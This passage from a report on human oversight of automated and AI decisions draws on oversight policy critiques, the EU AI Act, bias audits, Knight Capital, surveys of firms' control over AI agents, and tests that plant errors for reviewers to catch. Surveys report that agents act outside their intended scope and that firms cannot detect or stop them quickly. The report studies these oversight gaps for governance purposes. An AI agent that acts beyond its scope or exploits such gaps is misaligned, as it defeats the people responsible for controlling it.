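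Public statements are not much help either in judging how confident someone is in a system. Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in 2019, sounded very confident in the scheme in interviews, but he told the Commission that he had privately doubted it and had defended it because he felt bound to support government policy.

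## How oversight rules and procedures reassure without controlling

The lender's written policy might require a qualified underwriter to review every borderline application, and its files might hold a signature for each of the week's 1,000 cases. A board member could reasonably conclude from these that people control the decisions, but the signatures would look the same if the underwriters had accepted all 1,000 recommendations without opening a file.

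### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments also treat the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

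Green first argues that almost any human involvement satisfies a literal reading of a rule against solely automated decisions. An organisation can comply by adding someone who approves everything. The best-known rule of this kind is in the EU's data protection law, and the European Court of Justice has made it harder to evade. In a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the court held that a decision can still count as solely automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on the system's output, as Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Crediting Humans*.

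Policies that rely on discretion require reviewers to recognise when the system is wrong. Green cites research in which people followed bad recommendations and overruled good ones. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but they suggest reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other information. Green points out that judges can already disagree with risk scores and often do so badly, and that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

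Policymakers who wrongly believe that oversight works may accept systems they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a score that predicted his risk of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court had doubts about such scores but allowed courts to use them as long as judges exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

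Green also argues that these policies move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the front-line staff who use it and have little influence over its design.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty risk scores, and reviewers elsewhere have done well when they had information the system lacked. The claim about false security is plausible but rests on how officials and courts justified their decisions. Green did not measure how safe they thought the systems were, or test whether they would have rejected the systems without a human reviewer.

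### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic.

| Subject | Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system | It will work only in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, as when road markings are missing |
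| The system | It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not detect them, or may have no way to hand them over |
| People and system together | Automation does not influence human judgement | Recommendations shape which options people consider |
| People and system together | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may simply accept the output |
| People and system together | Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding the system |
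| People and system together | People and machines do better together | Each can make the other's weaknesses worse |
| People and system together | Operators have the means to override | The controls may be slow or unclear |
| People and system together | Explanations improve oversight | They may not reveal the cases that the system handles badly |
| People and system together | Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Faults can be subtle, and firms may test less |
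| The operator | Operators know what to do | Many organisations give them no clear guidance |
| The operator | Operators are able to do it | They may be distracted, or have to take over too suddenly |
| The operator | Operators have suitable intentions | Targets may reward speed over accuracy, as in Robodebt |

Polish job centres illustrate several of these problems. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers had the right to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A minister could have truthfully said that advisers had the power to correct the software while greatly overestimating how often they could use it.

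Reviewers may also have goals that differ from the policy's. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals, covering recruitment and lending. Professionals who received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias were no more inclined to follow them than those who received recommendations from a system without that feature, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender may therefore be relying on its underwriters to catch discrimination when they aren't looking for it.

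The EDPS supports most of its points with single cases. These show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include most AI used to judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

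These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 requires much more than a signature, and it addresses several of the assumptions that the EDPS rejects. But it does not set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. A lender could train its underwriters, give them a clear display and a working override button, and still find that they miss most of the system's errors. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and still checked it too little.

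### Rules on paper and work in practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, clients and the public expect them. If these structures get in the way of the work, an organisation can keep them in name and let staff do the job another way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because managers assume that staff are acting in good faith and avoid inspecting the work too closely. For example, a lender might add a review step to satisfy its regulator but allow only 90 seconds for each file. Its head of lending could then overestimate how much her underwriters check, even if nobody lied to her.

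The sociologist Angèle Christin found a similar split in criminal courts and online newsrooms (described in Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, *Computer Says No*, 2021). Managers stressed that their algorithmic tools were effective and up to date, while staff avoided using them as far as they could.

Power (1997) argued in *The Audit Society* that audits often fail to reveal such gaps. An organisation's work may be too extensive or specialised for outsiders to judge, so auditors check its internal controls instead. An auditor at the lender might confirm that every borderline file has a signature and that every underwriter has completed the training. Both could be true even if most of the system's errors get through. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without establishing whether the work is any good.

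### Exceptions at German lenders

German consumer lending only partly fits the idea of decoupling. Züger and colleagues held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' systems give each application a traffic-light rating. Staff should generally approve green applications and should reject red ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

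Staff used these powers. One interviewee recalled an employee manually processing a home loan for parents on parental leave because the standard route couldn't handle it. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily support him until then, but the system treated him as having no income. Overrides are most likely to help in cases like these, where a person knows something specific that the system cannot record.

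The interviews also gave reasons for doubt. Some lenders reject an application that looks sound if an employee has a bad feeling about it, and one adviser described colleagues who refused customers from a whole industry because of an earlier default. Many staff misunderstood the system they were supposed to question. Even some who used it closely called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. (Software that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the AI Act, and therefore outside Article 14.)

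One risk manager insisted that "people make the decisions". The study can't show how far that is true, because it includes no count of overrides and no comparison of their results with the system's. It does show that a formal right to override can matter in practice.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of Power's argument. It allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by DCWP, the city department that has enforced the law since July 2023.

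*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers may not mean that most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. If investigators find no audit, the employer may be breaking the law, may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or may have no tool that the law covers. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

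The definition can also allow employers to avoid an audit by involving a person in the decision. If a recruiter gives the score slightly less weight than the interview, the employer may not need an audit, even though the score can still decide who gets the job.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. The audits compare how often different groups succeed. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. US regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96 per cent of these ratios were above 0.8.

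That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because employers who expect a bad result have a reason not to publish, and many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women and 10 of 50 people who didn't state their sex. The published ratio of women's selection rate to men's leaves out the last group and is 0.84. If everyone in that group were a woman, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 threshold could often have fallen below it.

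Some news reports nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their hiring software was free of bias. Readers of those reports would have had more confidence in the tools than the audits justified, as Power's argument predicts. Neither study of the law examined what managers believed, so it is unclear whether the audits reassured the people who paid for them.

### Who gets the blame

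When an automated system fails, its operator may take the blame for decisions that other people made. Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and two officers faced discipline. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

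Blaming the operator can also protect a manager's belief in the procedure. If the head of lending treats each bad decision as one underwriter's lapse, she can still believe that review works when people do it properly. She may then replace the underwriter and keep a review process in which anyone would make the same mistakes.

Blame can also move from the person to the system. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, about 90 per cent of cases in the months before the change were low or moderate risk, but judges released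 defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of these.

After the change, lenient decisions in these cases rose by 50 per cent compared with the trend in high-risk cases. The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the rating in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though judges could have learned hardly anything new about them from the rating.

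Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but the legislature would share the blame if it had recommended release. Albright didn't measure blame, however, and judges may have followed the recommendation for other reasons, such as respect for the legislature's wishes.

If the explanation is right, any firm that relies on reviewers to disagree with a system has a problem. An underwriter who approves a bad loan can put some of the blame on the system if it recommended approval, but she takes all the blame if she went against its advice. She therefore has a personal reason to agree with the system, particularly when she is unsure, which is often when the firm most wants her judgement.

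### Why a human reviewer seems easier to understand

People may also find a human reviewer reassuring because they think they know how other people decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this with about 1,200 people online. Participants rated how well they understood how a person or an algorithm made a certain decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some did so immediately, while others first had to explain the process in detail.

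| Decision | Who makes it | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Assessing video interviews | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

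People initially claimed to understand the human much better than the algorithm. Having to explain the process lowered both ratings of understanding, but the rating for the human fell more, so most of the difference had been an illusion.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people find it very difficult. After trying to explain how a judge makes this decision, the first group lowered their ratings of how well they understood it by 1.38 points. The second group lowered theirs by only 0.48, because they had been less sure from the start. When the decision was made by an algorithm, the fall in ratings did not differ significantly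 between the groups.

The head of lending could make the same mistake. She can picture herself reading a borderline file carefully, so "an underwriter reviews it" seems to tell her what happens. If she heard that a second algorithm reviews it, she would probably ask how the algorithm works and how often it is wrong. The participants were members of the public, though, and they rated their understanding of a decision, not their control over it.

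### What procedures achieve without catching errors

A review procedure can be worth having even if it catches few errors. Züger and colleagues summarise nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish for people in automated processes. These include correcting the system, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down and being accountable for the result. A low catch rate is evidence only that reviewers are failing to correct the system.

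Procedures also create records, which can help outsiders discover that a safeguard doesn't work, even if the records falsely reassured the people who created them. The inquiry into Robodebt could establish who had received which warnings partly because officials had written briefings and sought legal advice. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much data was missing from New York's audits only because the law had made employers publish them.

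A person who has been refused a loan also needs someone with the power to reopen the case. Twelve of the policies Green studied include a right to human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this leaves the work of challenging a decision to the people it has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. If 5 of every 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal and the lender corrects 4 of those decisions, the other 96 applicants remain wrongly refused. The appeals process is worth keeping for the four people it helps, but the head of lending shouldn't count it as control over refusals.

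Naming a responsible person tells customers and regulators whom to ask, and may encourage that person to take more care. But Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for a decision only if they have the skills and knowledge to question the system behind it. They add that staff often had no say in whether to adopt the system. An underwriter who has 90 seconds for each file and no access to the applicant's documents can sign a decision, but she has almost no way to find out whether it is wrong.

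## What firms can see and stop

AI agents that process loan applications take many actions that nobody signs off on. The lender's control over them depends on whether its staff can see what the agents do and stop them in time. Several companies surveyed executives about this in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey by Illumio, a security software company. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) presents a survey by EY, an accounting and consulting firm. Two more surveys come from IBM, which sells AI and consulting: the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026) and *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*.

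| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems; 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| EY, December | 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that use AI agents | 65% can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access; 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents |
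| IBM Institute for Business Value, June | 2,000 senior technology executives | Two-thirds are accountable for outcomes in systems they don't fully control |
| IBM, October | 3,221 executives at organisations with 1,000 or more staff in Europe and the Middle East | 80% had an AI incident reach the board or top executives; 40% of those changed their AI governance policy or framework |

All three sponsors sell products or services that firms buy when they worry about controlling AI, so alarming results help their sales. The sponsors also decided what to ask and which results to publicise, though the answers may still be true. The figures are executives' own reports, and EY states that its 6 per cent category is not an assessment of whether anyone's controls work.

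### Confident answers

The 84 and 49 per cent figures in Illumio's survey come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show overconfidence. A head of lending can truthfully say that she sees which databases her agents use but can't reconstruct everything they did there. She overestimates what she can see only if she thinks that knowing which databases they used would let her find out what went wrong.

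In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, only 23 per cent claimed full visibility into their agents, according to ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps*. Rubrik's researchers thought even that was probably too high. The word "full" may explain much of the gap between this figure and the 84 per cent in the other survey, though the two surveys also questioned different people.

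Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* (2026) comes closer to comparing managers' confidence in their controls with the controls they have. Cequence, another security company, commissioned a survey in which 94 per cent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent said they limit agents to the access their tasks require. At least 61 per cent were therefore confident without having the limits that would justify it. The other organisations give agents broad permissions and review them periodically, rarely or never. Some of those agents may happen to have the right access, but their managers have weak grounds for thinking so.

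In the same survey, 65 per cent reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, including 29 per cent who reported measurable harm to the business. This does not necessarily contradict their confidence about access, because an agent can act outside its scope without having excess access. For example, an agent that needs e-mail to chase missing payslips can also use it to write to an applicant's employer. The sample was also small, at 202 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

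The best evidence of overestimation comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In it, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. At least half of all respondents must therefore have been highly confident and also made such a discovery. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that the survey covered 418 IT and security professionals and was sponsored by Token Security.

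Managers may also have good reason to feel confident if, for example, their firm searched its systems the month before and found 12 unknown agents. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask managers how many agents their firm runs, then search its systems and compare the two numbers, which none of these surveys did.

### Executives who say they lack control

The technology executives in IBM's June survey seem to recognise the limits of their control. Two-thirds answer for systems they don't fully control, 70 per cent said that teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track, and only 11 per cent felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 78 per cent of 500 US technology leaders said that adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.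 In IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), only 18 per cent of more than 1,600 heads of AI said they had full control over decisions about AI investment.

An executive can agree that she doesn't "fully" control a system and still overestimate her control. If her actions prevent 20 per cent of an agent's errors and she believes they prevent 60 per cent, she knows her control is incomplete but overestimates it threefold. IBM's wording also varies between the full report, which refers to "systems", and the press release (IBM, 2026), which refers to "AI systems". Executives who report a lack of control aren't always being candid, since they may also be making a case for a larger budget or preparing an excuse.

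Awareness may also differ between levels of a firm. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security company. Most respondents count AI agents as insiders, and 74 per cent said their board did not clearly understand the risk from insiders. If they are right, the people closest to the systems know how limited their control is, but their directors don't. Trellix did not ask the boards, however.

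IBM's October figures show that bad news sometimes reaches the leadership even though reports are filtered on the way, but they can't show how much of it doesn't. Incidents reached the leadership for 80 per cent of respondents, and 40 per cent of those (about 32 per cent of all respondents) changed their governance afterwards. Market Business News cautions against assuming that the rest did nothing, because a firm can retrain staff or change the software without rewriting its policy. "Incident" here covers anything from an agent failure to a data breach, and in some cases it may have been sensible to leave the policy alone.

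### Why a stop button may not be enough

In EY's survey, 65 per cent of leaders said they could halt an agent immediately, but only 52 per cent said they monitored most or all of their agents live. So at least 13 per cent said they could stop an agent at once but did not report live monitoring of most of their agents. These firms may not know to stop an agent until a customer reports a problem.

To stop a faulty agent, someone has to notice that something is wrong and work out which system is causing it. A person with authority has to decide that stopping it is worth the disruption. The command has to work, and afterwards the firm has to deal with whatever the agent has already done. The damage depends on the whole of that time:

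number of faulty actions = actions per hour × hours until the agent stops.

Respondents to Trellix's survey said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight, figures that cover incidents caused by employees as well as by AI. If the lender's agents process 10,000 applications a week around the clock, they handle about 60 an hour, so a fault that affects every application would reach about 900 in those 15 hours. Making the stop command work in one second instead of one minute would spare about one applicant.

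In Cequence's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent said they needed hours and manual steps. Executives in IBM's June survey reported that 17 per cent of incidents took more than four hours to contain. These figures are little help in judging the risk from any one agent, because four hours may be harmless for an agent that drafts internal summaries and ruinous for one that moves money.

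Netskope (2026), also a security vendor, reports that 91 per cent of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has done it. Late discovery matters little if the firm can still reverse the action, as when a bank finds a wrong interest rate in a draft offer and corrects it before anyone signs. But many firms seem unsure that they could reverse an agent's actions. In Rubrik's survey, 88 per cent of respondents said they couldn't roll them back without disrupting their systems.

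Recovery plans can also make managers feel in control. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026) reports a study, supported by Rubrik, in which 95 per cent of organisations had a target time for recovering from an incident. Nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined, and only 30 per cent of organisations had robust, fully tested means of rolling back agents' actions. The 804 respondents were senior decision-makers at large firms in nine countries, and all the firms used agents.

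It can also be unclear who has the authority to stop a system. In IBM's October survey, 98 per cent of executives said that their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but a board committee is unlikely to be available at night to decide whether to suspend lending. When asked who is accountable for harm done by an AI agent, only 17 per cent gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

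### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings and paid $12 million. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

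Knight's software, which ran on eight servers, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician missed one server. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg. When orders for the new programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

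Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

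Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the order software and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed a problem as soon as trading began, because a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, so the person watching had to know the figure. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell which system was responsible.

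While the technology team looked for the cause, the software kept trading. The team was competent and had full access to the system, but it made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

Knight had no procedure for staff to follow in a serious incident. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its order doesn't describe anyone asking for permission to disconnect or being refused it. But a wrong decision would have had serious consequences, because Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and the faulty software alone for at least 1 per cent. Disconnecting the software would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and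 nobody knew at the time what the fault was.

Disconnecting the software could only limit the damage, because Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. While staff diagnosed the fault, the software kept adding to the positions that Knight later had to unwind.

### What Knight's managers believed

The SEC's order is unusual in recording what executives believed before the failure. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed the firm's controls complied with the rule. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and they believed the same.

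Their belief rested on a review that mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that each worked as intended. The review did not consider what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned. Such a list can include a control that works perfectly but would do nothing in the accident that eventually happens.

Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether it could stop other systems from sending wrong orders.

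This is better evidence of an illusion of control than most corporate disasters provide, but it is incomplete. The executives wrongly believed that their controls met a legal standard, but nobody had asked them how quickly they could stop a runaway system, and they might have answered cautiously. The SEC also wrote its account after the outcome was known, which makes an unread e-mail look more important than it would have at 8:01 that morning.

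An AI agent at a lender would probably do damage more slowly than Knight's software, so people would have longer to react. But its mistakes could be harder to spot. Millions of unwanted trades leave a firm with a large, visible holding of shares, while 900 loan offers with the wrong terms look much like correct offers.

### Figures from AI developers

Companies that develop AI also have to supervise agents, and some of their statements about it are better evidence than others. Matt Lyteson, a chief information officer at IBM, writes in the foreword to the June report that IBM has had to confront the fact that "manual oversight doesn't scale". The remark is frank, but he gives no figures, so as evidence it is much like an executive's answer to a survey.

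Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, by contrast, measured how often people refused them. A firm could learn more from a similar test with its own agents than from asking its managers whether they feel able to intervene, especially if it first asked the managers how many planted commands they expected their staff to refuse.

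## Which measures bring belief closer to fact

A firm can bring its managers' perceived control closer to their actual control by testing how much difference their actions make, or by changing the work so that their actions make more difference. An untested change may raise confidence without raising control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display meant to help people find errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, which a firm would have missed if it had only asked its staff how well the display worked.

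### Planting known errors

A firm can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by mixing wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues did this with 20 primary care doctors, who reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal with them properly, which implies a catch rate of 25 to 35 per cent. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They did not estimate their own catch rate, so this is only a rough comparison of belief with fact.

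The lender could run a fuller test on its underwriters. Suppose the system is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 borderline applications they review each week. Over ten weeks, the lender adds 300 test files made from old applications with the names changed. The system's recommendation is right in 200 of them and wrong in 100, for instance because a payslip shows less income than the applicant declared. The lender tells underwriters that tests take place but not when, and blocks payment on the test files so that a missed error can't become a loan. Before anyone sees the results, the head of lending writes down how many of the 100 errors she expects the team to catch.

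A second analyst should first check that a careful underwriter could find each planted error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 wrong AI scores in a test of people who rate teaching videos. They had to discard eight because the right score was unclear or the video alone did not reveal the mistake.

Suppose the underwriters catch 45 of the 100 errors and wrongly change 10 of the 200 right recommendations. The margin of error for the catch rate, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

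1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.10.

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 35 and 55 per cent. If the head of lending expected 80, she clearly overestimated it, but if she expected 50, the test can't show whether she was wrong. Halving that range would take 400 planted errors.

The test measures the team but is a poor way to rank individuals, because with 20 underwriters, each sees only about five planted errors. Someone who catches three of five could have a true catch rate of between about 23 and 88 per cent.

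The margin also covers only chance, and the planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71. All the reviewers missed the same seven errors, and in each of those Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If the lender plants only payslips with the wrong income, it won't learn whether its underwriters notice a missing payslip.

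### Missed errors and false alarms

At these rates, the underwriters would correct 45 wrong recommendations a week and wrongly overturn 45 right ones, so their review would leave accuracy unchanged. The head of lending might tell them to be more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight, separating a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error, given the same evidence). A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

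A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the underwriters, d′ is −0.13 − (−1.65), or about 1.52. The table shows what would happen to a week's 1,000 borderline cases if they changed their response bias or their sensitivity. It assumes that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations.

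| Underwriters | d′ | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 1.52 | 21% | 1% | 21 | 9 |
| As tested | 1.52 | 45% | 5% | 45 | 45 |
| More suspicious | 1.52 | 75% | 20% | 75 | 180 |
| Better informed | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 |

Suspicious underwriters catch most of the errors, but they spoil 105 more decisions than they correct. That may be acceptable if a bad loan costs far more than a lost customer. But a manager who sees only the catch rate rise from 45 to 75 per cent would think that review had improved, even though the underwriters had become no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

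*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI systems that check other systems' work. In one version of the test, giving them a record of the steps behind the work made them reject 21 percentage points more of the correct work but hardly changed their ability to detect errors.

Response bias also depends on how common errors are. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so they find fewer and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If a lender tested its underwriters on a special batch of files, half of them wrong, they could catch a larger share of the errors than they ever would in an ordinary week. Adding only ten planted errors a week to 1,000 real cases avoids most of this problem.

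### Planted threats at airports

Many airports routinely plant errors. Software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real baggage and then shows screeners whether they found the threat. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of planted threat images. They had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images. After correcting for the extra missed threats in this sample, they estimated that 34 per cent of planted images looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners who recognise a fake image may score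 well without being equally good at finding real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, but in a different test, so comparing it with the 88 per cent detection rate doesn't show how much planted images inflate the score.

Planting errors can also improve performance, which is useful but complicates the measurement. In one of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 81 students searched screens for two rare letters. Adding screens with known targets raised the share of the other targets they found from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. For the letter the researchers planted more often, the share rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. If the lender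 plants mostly forged payslips, its underwriters may get better at finding them, and the test will overstate how well they find misread contracts.

The benefit may not hold everywhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

Test results are also useful only if someone acts on them. The GAO, which audits US federal agencies, reported in 2016 that individual airports had failed to submit some of their planted-image results, which limited the use of those results in training. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that covert tests at airports had improved, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked. A board that hears "we test our reviewers" could be reassured even if nobody has acted on the results. None of this research checked whether managers judged their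 control more accurately once they knew the results.

### Comparison groups and override scores

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether their interventions improve results such as repayment. To measure that, the lender needs similar cases in which nobody intervened. Zalando got such cases by blocking overrides at random. Its experiments are strong evidence because they took place in a working company with real customers. However, blocking the more promising overrides reduced profit.

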